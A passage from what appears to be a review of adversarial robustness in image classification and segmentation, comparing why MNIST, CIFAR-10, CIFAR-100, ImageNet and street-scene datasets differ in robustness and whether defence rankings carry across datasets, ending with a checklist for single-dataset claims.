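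The other factor is the distance between classes. Saturation moves images further apart, and robust accuracy generally rose with this distance. To separate the two factors, the team reduced the contrast of the original and rounded MNIST images until their classes were as close together as those of smoothed MNIST, measured by the ℓ2 distances between each class and the nearest images of other classes.

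| Distance between classes | Smoothed MNIST | Original MNIST, lower contrast | Rounded MNIST, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

Robust accuracy differs by up to nine points between datasets with the same distance, so distance explains at most part of the difference. The rounded digits probably do best because no pixel is near mid-grey. In the bottom row, their pixel values are about 0.1 and 0.9, so a change of 0.3 can't move any of them past 0.5, and black pixels remain distinguishable from white ones. Smoothing puts many pixels close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to push them across.

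### Contrast and image size

Pan and Zufelt tested the effect of contrast more directly. They halved or doubled the contrast of each dataset, trained ordinary networks on the results and attacked those networks. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed between 97.97% and 98.44%. Under attack at 2/255, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others, and under a single-step attack at 16/255 the gap reached 33 points. Higher contrast usually improved accuracy under attack on both CIFAR datasets as well, although doubling it sometimes reduced accuracy at 16/255.

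The fixed attack budget partly explains this result. Halving an image's contrast halves every difference between pixels but leaves ε the same, so an attack at 8/255 on the half-contrast image is about as strong as one at 16/255 on the original. Similarly, a fixed budget is a larger share of the contrast in a low-contrast photograph than in a black-and-white image of a digit.

Pan and Zufelt's tests of image size, described earlier, are harder to interpret because the best size differed between datasets. Adding a defence also changed how the sizes ranked. When they compressed the images as JPEGs before classification, larger images usually did better at small attack budgets because they kept more useful detail. This advantage shrank or disappeared as the budget grew.

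Shrinking an image removes detail as well as pixel values, so these tests don't isolate the effect of the number of values. On resized CIFAR-10 images, networks trained from scratch never exceeded 65% clean accuracy, so the researchers had to start from a network trained on images of the original size. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the results only show how fragile undefended networks are.

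### Digits and objects in the same picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in both their images and their task. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio, 2021) separates the effects of these two differences by blending MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in equal parts. The digits and photographs were paired at random, so neither could be used to predict the other. Some networks were trained to name the digit in the blended image, and others to name the object.

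They enlarged MNIST to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, so every network received 3,072 values. They trained each kind of network 20 times and used a single-step attack at budgets from 0 to 0.3. They measured robustness as the average accuracy over this range divided by clean accuracy, so a score of 1 means the attack had no effect.

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | Network with one hidden layer |
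|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, name the digit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Robustness differs between the two middle rows, which share the same images, and between the two digit rows, which share the same task. Kunhardt and colleagues therefore concluded that both the images and the task affect robustness. A third network, LeNet, showed the same pattern.

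The study is also evidence against image size as the cause of the robustness gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, since robustness remained much higher on MNIST even when its images were enlarged to contain as many values as CIFAR-10 images. But the enlarged digits contain no new information, so they are not equivalent to naturally larger images.

Blending halves the digit's contrast, which alone could lower the score from 0.57. The digit in a blended image is a few bold strokes, while recognizing the object often depends on faint texture, so comparing the two tasks also compares how visible their evidence is. The object scores are also close to the floor. A network that falls from 80% accuracy to 10%, the level of guessing, would score about 0.13, so the difference between 0.08 and 0.14 means little.

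Training on one dataset before the other had a small effect by comparison. ResNet-50 scored 0.57 on MNIST whether or not it had first been trained on CIFAR-10. Like Pan and Zufelt's study, this one used no adversarial training. It also used a single-step attack, which is weak, so the exact scores would probably change under PGD.

### Does a larger image make attacks unavoidable?

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) argues that large images are fragile for purely geometric reasons. It treats an image with n values as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which a classifier divides into regions, one for each class. When n is large, nearly all points in any region that occupies at most half the cube lie close to the region's boundary. An attacker can therefore move almost any of these points across the boundary with a small change to the image.

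The theorem says that an image from such a class is either misclassified already or open to an ℓ2 attack of length ε with probability at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

U measures how concentrated the class is, and equals 1 if its images are spread evenly over the cube. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* gives this version of the formula, which corrects a misprint in the original exponent. With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for an image of any size. A change of length 1, divided equally among an image's values, shifts each value by 4.6 brightness steps in a CIFAR image but only 0.7 in an ImageNet crop, so the attack is harder to see in the larger image.

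The theorem provides almost no information about the usual ℓ∞ budgets. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. No proof could give a much stronger guarantee for two classes spread evenly over the cube, because only 6% of images are vulnerable in one such case, the single-value problem from Ding and colleagues.

Its other weakness is U. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* estimated how much of the cube real classes fill, using photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and pictures from ten image generators. The researchers rotated the axes to fit the data, drew the smallest box they could around each class, and found that its volume was roughly e^(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. These figures are rough because the researchers had to add many altered copies of each photograph to make the calculation possible.

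Even the lower figure makes the theorem useless in practice. U is at least e^(λn), so with λ = 0.80 the guarantee applies only when the attacker changes a typical value by about half the range from black to white. Real attacks succeed with changes of a few brightness steps or less.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute differences in robustness more to the distribution of the data than to the number of dimensions. For example, copying each MNIST pixel into a block adds dimensions, but a classifier can average each block back into one pixel, so the larger images are no harder to defend at the same ℓ∞ budget.

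### The same pictures at four sizes

*The Role of Input Dimensionality* also tested real networks on these three collections, at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, while keeping the subject and number of images fixed. The researchers trained 192 networks, some of them adversarially, and measured the change needed to fool each one on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

The table converts their results for the most robust network at each size into the typical change per value and the total ℓ2 length.

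| Images | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, 15 classes | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food, 30 classes | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators, 10 classes | 2.1 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Larger images needed a smaller change per value, so attacks on them are harder to see. But the total ℓ2 length of the change grew with image size in all three collections, so larger images would be harder to attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget. Whether larger images are less robust therefore depends on the norm and on how the budget scales with image size.

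Image size explains only part of the difference in robustness. At 64 × 64 pixels, the seed images already needed a change three times as large as the generated images did to fool the network. A network can identify which generator made an image only from faint traces, which are easy to disturb.

### Networks that grow more sensitive with image size

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the networks rather than the images. They point out that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, and that the extra detail should help a classifier.

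Their argument starts with a single artificial neuron that adds up d input values, each multiplied by a weight. Programmers normally start training with random weights of about 1/√d, which keeps the neuron's output at a similar size for any d. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight, so all the effects add up:

change in output ≈ d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, for most common networks before training, vulnerability to adversarial attacks grows with the square root of the number of input values, whatever the network's layout. By this rule, the same ε has about twice as much effect on a CIFAR-10 image as on an MNIST image, and about 14 times as much on an ImageNet crop as on an MNIST image.

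In experiments, the effect of image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. Increasingly strong penalties on large gradients weakened the effect and eventually eliminated it. Since the images stayed the same, this is evidence that the effect comes partly from how people build and train networks.

The √d rule can't explain the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10, however. Multiplying each budget by √d gives 8.4 for MNIST at 0.3 and 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which would make MNIST the harder dataset to defend if nothing else mattered. In the experiment with four image sizes, the rule also predicts that the change needed per value should shrink to about a sixth between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400, but it shrank only to between a fifth and two-fifths.

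### Are the classes too close together?

If an image of a cat and an image of a dog were almost identical, no classifier could be robust on both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels, leaving out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. A robust classifier is possible if this distance is more than 2ε, because changing each pixel by at most ε then cannot make two images from different classes identical.

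The table also gives the results of their adversarial training under ten steps of PGD. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with merged classes. The last column is the difference in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked test images.

| Dataset | Budget ε | Smallest distance | Distance divided by 2ε | Robust accuracy | Gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
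| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 98.0% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 43.5% | 49.9 points |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 54.2% | 25.7 points |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 82.3% | 8.2 points |

All four datasets pass the separation test. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect robust classifier exists for data as well separated as these samples. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If classes are at least 2r apart, an image changed by less than r is still closest to its own class.

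The proof assumes a classifier that knows every possible image of each class, and nobody can build one from 50,000 examples. The result rules out overlapping classes as the reason for low robustness, but it doesn't show that a network can learn the right boundaries.

Separation also poorly predicts which dataset is easier to defend. Relative to their budgets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 are almost equally separated, but robust accuracy is 98.0% on MNIST and 43.5% on CIFAR-10. At the more usual MNIST budget of 0.3, the ratio falls to 1.2, yet Mądry and colleagues still reached 89.3% robust accuracy. One reason may be that an ℓ∞ distance depends on a single pixel. Ding and colleagues chose ℓ2 distances because the ℓ∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1.

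The last column is more informative. As in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of the attacked training images correctly but did much worse on new ones. Similarly, when Ding and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 network four times as wide, its robust accuracy rose from 50.4% to 90.3% on training images but fell from 45.5% to 43.2% on test images.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, which fits the earlier finding that robust learning needs more examples. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With the TRADES loss, dropout raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4% on SVHN and from 46.6% to 49.0% on CIFAR-10, but with standard adversarial training it didn't improve robust accuracy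 on CIFAR-10.

### The number and similarity of classes

MNIST and CIFAR-10 both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain why robustness differs between them. It could still affect robustness on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have more classes.

A tighter form of the theorem from Shafahi and colleagues gives a reason to expect robustness to fall as the number of classes grows. With more classes, each has a smaller region, and points in a smaller region are closer to its edge. For images spread evenly over the cube and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, at least 6% of images must be misclassified or open to attack when there are two classes of equal size, 13% when there are ten and 23% when there are 1,000. Real images are not spread evenly, so only the direction of the trend is useful.

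Three experiments point the same way:

- *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained ordinary networks on more and more classes from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Robustness tended to fall as classes were added, with some random variation. The amount of training data grew at the same time.
- *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) held the total at 10,000 training images and still found a fall. But each extra class then left fewer images for the others.
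- *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) kept all the images and merged some classes into one called "other". It counted only attacks that moved an image into or out of one chosen class, so the attacker's goal stayed the same. Going from ten classes to six helped little, but going to four or two made the networks much more robust.

The merging experiment is the most convincing because it changed neither the images nor the definition of success. However, merging makes the "other" class much larger than the remaining classes.

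*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) introduced Restricted ImageNet, which merges similar classes on a larger scale. It groups about 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine kinds of animal, such as dogs, birds and insects, and drops the rest. The dog group combines 118 classes. The researchers made it because adversarial training on the full dataset was too difficult and required too much computation. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) used it for the same reason.

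As with CIFAR-100's coarse labels, merging removes the attacker's easiest targets. Mistaking one dog breed for another no longer counts as an error.

Yang and colleagues measured 82.3% accuracy under attack on Restricted ImageNet, but this doesn't show how much merging labels helps, because their budget of 0.005 is only 1.3 brightness steps, about a third of the usual ImageNet budget and a sixth of the one they used for CIFAR-10. The attack still cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 7.9%. Measuring the effect of merging would require training the same network on the same photographs, once with the original labels and once with the merged ones, at the same budget.

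### Where the explanations conflict

Shafahi and colleagues attribute differences in robustness to the data, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute them to the networks. The results in *The Role of Input Dimensionality* fit either view. The strongest evidence that the data are responsible comes from Ding and colleagues, who raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 35 points by changing only the pixel values. The strongest evidence that the networks are responsible is that penalising large gradients removed the effect of image size. These findings are compatible, since one comes from comparing different kinds of image and the other from comparing sizes of the same image.

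The distribution of pixel values is the best-supported explanation for the original robustness gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST's pixels are nearly black or white, so a network can ignore changes as large as 0.3. Making the digits greyer or pushing the photographs' pixel values towards the extremes narrows the gap. Neither image size nor the smallest distance between classes predicts the gap.

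SVHN has the same image format, number of classes and perturbation budget as CIFAR-10. If image size explained robustness, the two datasets would do equally well, and if the closest pair of classes explained it, CIFAR-10 would do better. Yang and colleagues found that SVHN did better, by 54.2% to 43.5%. Black-and-white pixels can't be the reason either, because SVHN's digits are colour photographs.

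The two remaining explanations for SVHN's lead are that digits vary less in shape than animals and vehicles, and that SVHN has more training images (73,257 to CIFAR-10's 50,000). Training the same network on 50,000 SVHN images would show how much of the 11-point difference comes from the extra data.

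## Whether a result on one dataset holds on another

Robustness depends so heavily on the dataset that a model's score on CIFAR-10 can't predict its score on ImageNet. The ranking of defences could still hold, so that a defence that beats another on CIFAR-10 also beats it on ImageNet. Researchers rely on this whenever they develop a method on a small dataset. The evidence that rankings hold is fairly good for image classifiers, at least when one defence leads by a large margin, but much weaker for segmentation models.

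### Reading the averages side by side

The next table adds a ratio to Bunzel's averages for the four RobustBench tracks: mean robust accuracy divided by mean clean accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 48% |
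| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 64% |

ImageNet models keep a slightly larger share of their clean accuracy under attack than CIFAR-10 models, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. This is probably mainly because ImageNet models are tested with a smaller perturbation budget. The ConvNeXt-B model that Singh and colleagues trained on ImageNet kept 74% of its clean accuracy at 4/255 but only 40% at 8/255, which rose to 46% after further training at 8/255. At equal budgets, the share this model keeps looks closer to that of the average CIFAR-100 model than to that of the average CIFAR-10 model.

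The averages also depend on which models people submitted. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, and those from 2024 had 77.35%, so a list with more recent entries has a higher average. About a quarter of the ℓ∞ models on each CIFAR dataset used extra training data, compared with one of the 30 ImageNet models, but ImageNet has 25 times as many training images as CIFAR.

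CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 give the fairest comparison because they have the same image size, attack budget and number of training images. The ratio falls from 61% on CIFAR-10 to 48% on CIFAR-100.

The ratio shouldn't replace the two accuracies. A model with 40% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy has a ratio of 75%, higher than any ℓ∞ average in the table, but it classifies fewer attacked images correctly than the average CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model.

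### What robustness costs on each dataset

Bunzel mainly asks how much clean accuracy a robust model loses. The answer depends on which ordinary model it is compared with. This table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Dataset and norm | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 |
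| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Robustness reduces accuracy most on CIFAR-100 in every column. The reduction is larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 in the first and last columns, but smaller in the middle one.

The middle column is unreliable because the ordinary ImageNet models range from 38.1% accuracy, for models trained on very few examples, to 91.0%. The first column has a different problem because the 91.0% comes from CoCa, a model trained on billions of web images. The comparison therefore mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the accuracy gained from extra data. Bunzel also calculated the gap using a public leaderboard's labels to exclude models trained on extra data, but CoCa's 91.0% is still the best score after filtering.

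The last column gives the fairest comparison because it counts only exact architecture matches, though few CIFAR-100 models have an exact match. When Bunzel also allowed similar architectures, the CIFAR-100 loss rose from 14.0 to 17.5 points.

On average, the ten most robust models in each track also trail the best ordinary model in accuracy on clean images, by about 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under either norm, 13 on ImageNet and 21 on CIFAR-100.

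### Which model leads each track

Some figure captions in Bunzel's paper contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average is 87.49%. The leading models are worth checking against RobustBench's package page for this reason.

| Track | Highest robust accuracy, Bunzel | Highest robust accuracy, RobustBench package |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 75.28% | 73.71% |
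| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 87.28% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 44.78% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 62.12% | 59.68% |

In Bunzel's ranking, a network modified with MeanSparse leads all four tracks. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal features of a trained network. On the package page, Croce and colleagues place MeanSparse second in both CIFAR-10 tracks, behind a model from Bartoldson and colleagues for ℓ∞ and a 2023 model trained on diffusion-generated images for ℓ2. They also list RaWideResNet-70-16 at 71.07% without MeanSparse and 68.94% with it.

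If RobustBench's lower figures for MeanSparse reflect successful outside attacks, AutoAttack overestimated the method's robustness on three datasets. Similar results across datasets don't establish that a defense is robust, because the attack may have failed in the same way on all of them.

### Comparing the order of methods

MixedNUTS has higher robust accuracy than DKL on CIFAR-100 and also on CIFAR-10 (69.71% versus 67.73%). But MixedNUTS combines two large networks, while DKL uses one smaller network, so the lead on both datasets may only be due to size.

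A better test compares many methods on the same network. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, list AutoAttack scores on both CIFAR datasets for twelve training methods, all with a small network called PreActResNet-18. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree:

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. A value of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

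The methods ranked first to fourth, eighth and ninth have the same rank on both datasets. Of the other six, two move by two places and four by one place, so Σd² = 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12. With n = 12, Spearman's rank correlation is very high, at ρ = 1 − 72/1,716 = 0.96.

Some of the disagreement between the two rankings may come from how the results were reported. MAIL, which gives some training images more weight than others, is one of the two methods that move two places. It ranks tenth on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100, where its robust accuracy is 16.70%. But another table in the same paper lists MAIL at 22.44% on CIFAR-100 with a nearly identical network, which would rank it tenth on both datasets. Wang and colleagues collected most of these figures from earlier papers, which may have used different settings.

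### Small leads often disappear

The high correlation comes mostly from large differences between methods. CIFAR-10 scores range from 37.20% to 51.65%, and methods that far apart rarely change order, while methods with similar scores do so more often. Wang and colleagues also trained four common methods themselves, three times each, on three datasets and two networks. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

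| Network | Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 46.74% | 25.02% | 17.07% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 47.62% | 24.51% | 16.60% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 46.70% | 25.00% | 17.18% |
| ResNet-18 | Cons-AT | 47.72% | 25.39% | 17.60% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 50.96% | 27.27% | 20.00% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 51.88% | 27.71% | 20.02% |
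| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 50.89% | 27.97% | 21.07% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Cons-AT | 50.83% | 27.74% | 20.64% |

MART gives extra weight to training images that the model misclassifies. Cons-AT crops or recolours an image in two different ways, attacks both copies, and trains the model to give similar predictions for them.

With ResNet-18, TRADES does better than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but worse on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With the larger network, it does better on both CIFAR datasets and equally well on Tiny ImageNet. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the network as well as the dataset, which tests on ResNet-18 alone would not show.

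MART's rank also changes between datasets. With the larger network, it is third of four on CIFAR-10, nearly tied with the methods ranked second and fourth, but first on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Most of these gaps are below one percentage point, which is about the size of the improvements claimed for many new defences.

MART is also a clearer example than MeanSparse of a weak attack producing consistent results. MART with ResNet-18 is the best of the four methods on all three datasets under ten-step PGD, but it is narrowly last on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Checking the PGD result on two more datasets would have increased confidence in a ranking that a stronger attack overturns.

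### A comparison that includes ImageNet

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The paper's new method, HICAT, is meant to stop a network from relying on misleading backgrounds while still letting it use helpful ones. The network is WideResNet-28-10 on all three datasets, and the perturbation budget is 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other two.

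The top three methods by AutoAttack accuracy are the same on all three datasets. The rank correlation with CIFAR-10 is 0.95 for CIFAR-100 and 0.93 for ImageNet. But the top two methods are HICAT and its predecessor from the same team, which may have tuned them more carefully than the rest. Without those two, only six methods remain, and the correlations fall to 0.89 and 0.83.

Some other numbers in the paper are a reason for caution. In a table of models trained with added synthetic images, WideResNet-28-10 beats ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by exactly 2.50 points for seven of the eight methods. Separate training runs would almost never produce differences this regular. The cause could be a copying error or an undisclosed adjustment. The main results may well be sound, but the comparison by Wang and colleagues is safer evidence.

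Luo and colleagues also transferred attacks between the two CIFAR datasets, building adversarial examples with one and testing them on models trained on the other. HICAT had the highest accuracy in both directions. However, all five methods scored higher on CIFAR-100 under a transferred single-step attack than on unaltered images in the main comparison. MART, for example, scored 60.41% under attack and 54.69% without one. An attack shouldn't make a model more accurate, so the two tests probably used different images, labels or models. The transfer test also measures whether a perturbation transfers, whereas a method's rank depends on new attacks built against each model.

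### Is CIFAR-100 a better choice than CIFAR-10?

Wang and colleagues compared their method, RAAT, with nine earlier ones on CIFAR-100. They chose this dataset because they expect it to be closer to large practical problems, and they cite a concern that CIFAR-10 may not be representative of training with stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network on small batches of images. They also considered Tiny ImageNet, but most of the earlier papers had no results on it.

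Their own comparison of twelve methods weakens the case against CIFAR-10, since the methods rank almost identically on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is still a useful second test, but it is a poor way to check whether a result holds on larger or more detailed images, because its images are as small as CIFAR-10's.

A method's rank can depend as much on the score as on the dataset. Wang and colleagues rank RAAT first on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, at 42.09%. It comes fourth of ten by robust accuracy alone, at 25.65%.

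Models can also rank differently when the classes stay the same and only the image conditions change. In the RobustBench tutorial, Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 test images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Robustness to small perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to bad weather. Fog is an unusually bad case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the full set of corruptions.

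### Segmentation models on ADE20K and Cityscapes

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), the largest comparison of segmentation models, tests 76 models, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). For each model, it records the lowest mIoU under three 20-step attacks (PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD) and the lowest mIoU under 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and snow.

They then compared ADE20K with Cityscapes, using separately trained versions of each design. They describe the agreement in words rather than coefficients:

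| Test | Agreement between ADE20K and Cityscapes |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | high, with no outliers |
| Corruptions | weak |
| ℓ2 attacks | weak |
| ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 | impossible to judge, because scores are close to zero |

The VOC results appear separately, so this comparison covers only two of the three main datasets. The researchers conclude from it that future work need not test every dataset exhaustively, especially for performance on unaltered images. That advice is reasonable for unaltered images but not for attack research, where the agreement between datasets ranges from weak to unmeasurable.

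### Why 8/255 leaves nothing to rank

Nearly all of the 76 models had ordinary training, and Croce and colleagues found that such models can already fail at 1/255. When every model's mIoU is near zero, ranks depend on tiny differences. If three models score 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, a few pixels of a rare class can reorder them, so a rank correlation between two such lists means very little.

The scores that remain after an attack can be misleading. At 8/255, Mask2Former, a newer design, seemed slightly more robust than the other models. But its architecture doesn't provide the per-pixel loss that SegPGD and CosPGD need, so the researchers attacked it only with PGD, while they scored most other models by the worst result of three attacks. They tested it again on ADE20K with a smaller budget of 2/255 and 40 steps of PGD. Mask2Former had an mIoU of 0.35%, while a small version of SegFormer, a transformer-based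 model, had 3.8%. They concluded that Mask2Former is harder to attack, not more robust.

Scores were higher under the ℓ2 attacks, and the models that did best on unaltered images also tended to do best under these attacks. But the attacks may have been very weak. The paper gives the ℓ2 budget as 64 without stating the scale. If that means 64 brightness steps, it is 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, about a hundredth of the largest ℓ2 change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on a 512 × 512 image. If 64 is already on the 0–1 scale, an attack that starts from the original image and takes 20 steps of length 0.1 can change the image by at most 2. Either way, the results don't show that segmentation models resist ℓ2 attacks in general.

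A more useful comparison would test ordinary models at several budgets below 1/255 and robust models at 4/255 and 8/255. The few existing results for robust models suggest that a training method that does better on one dataset also does better on another, but by a different margin. In tests by Halmosi and colleagues, training only on SegPGD images gave higher pixel accuracy under attack than training only on PGD images, by 7 points on VOC and 18 on Cityscapes.

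Results on corruptions hold across datasets better than results on attacks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also tested Cityscapes models on ACDC's photographs of real fog, rain, snow and night. Models with high average scores on the artificial corruptions also did well on ACDC. Artificial snow alone was a good predictor of ACDC results, but artificial fog and brightness changes were weak predictors.

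### Lessons from classification that failed on street scenes

Findings about classifiers may not apply to segmentation. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested this with eight network designs on 346 VOC images and the 500 Cityscapes validation images, which they reduced to 1024 × 512 pixels. They used attack budgets from 0.25 to 32 brightness steps and measured robustness as each model's IoU under attack divided by its IoU on unaltered images. Most findings were the same on both datasets, including that networks built on ResNet were more robust than those built on the older VGG design.

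Mądry and colleagues found that small networks were the most vulnerable classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Arnab and colleagues found that on Cityscapes, E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 341 times as many. The two comparisons aren't quite the same, because Mądry and colleagues widened a single design, while Arnab and colleagues compared different designs. E-Net has shortcut connections between layers that Dilated-Net lacks.

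Single-step attacks were also surprisingly strong on Cityscapes. When one such attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 levels, PSPNet kept 27.9% of its original IoU on VOC but only 2.5% on Cityscapes. When large changes were allowed on Cityscapes, the attack even seemed to do more damage than a multi-step attack, which should have been at least as effective. Arnab and colleagues suggested that Cityscapes' similar scenes, or its labels for surfaces such as road, might make networks more vulnerable to single-step attacks.

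Part of this result probably comes from the attacks. The many-step attack in their main comparison had to push pixels towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, whereas any error counted as a success for the single-step attack. The difference between the datasets disappeared under the later attacks by Halmosi and colleagues, which reduced an ordinary PSPNet's score to zero on both.

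Later work has changed some of the paper's other conclusions:

- Arnab and colleagues recommended choosing naturally robust networks for safety-critical uses. Their best was DeepLab v2, which combines predictions from three image sizes. Under a many-step attack at 8/255, it kept 21.5% of its IoU, compared with 15.5% for the version that uses only full-size images. Since stronger attacks defeat almost all ordinary models at this budget, choosing among them is no substitute for adversarial training.
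- They described adversarial training as ineffective on CIFAR-10. The best model on RobustBench now has 73.71% robust accuracy there.
- The finding about network size has held up better. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* also found only a weak link between the number of parameters and robustness, although scores near zero make any such link hard to detect.

### A checklist for claims based on one dataset

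1. **What is supposed to carry over?** A large lead over another method often holds on a second dataset. The score itself doesn't, and the size of the lead usually changes.
2. **Is the lead large enough?** Differences of less than about one point can reverse with a new dataset or network, so look for repeated training runs and at least two networks.
3. **Did every method use the same network, training data and image size?** If not, the larger model or dataset may explain a win on both datasets.
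4. **Was the attack strong enough?** Check this before looking at a second dataset, because a weak attack can give the same wrong order on both.
5. **Are the scores far enough from zero?** If every model has failed, ask for results at a smaller budget.
6. **Are the budgets comparable?** A score at 4/255 on ImageNet and one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 don't show which dataset is harder to defend.
7. **Does the second dataset test the doubtful part of the claim?** CIFAR-100 can test whether a CIFAR-10 result survives more classes, but testing larger, more detailed images requires ImageNet. A claim about driving needs street scenes, preferably from more than one region and in bad weather.
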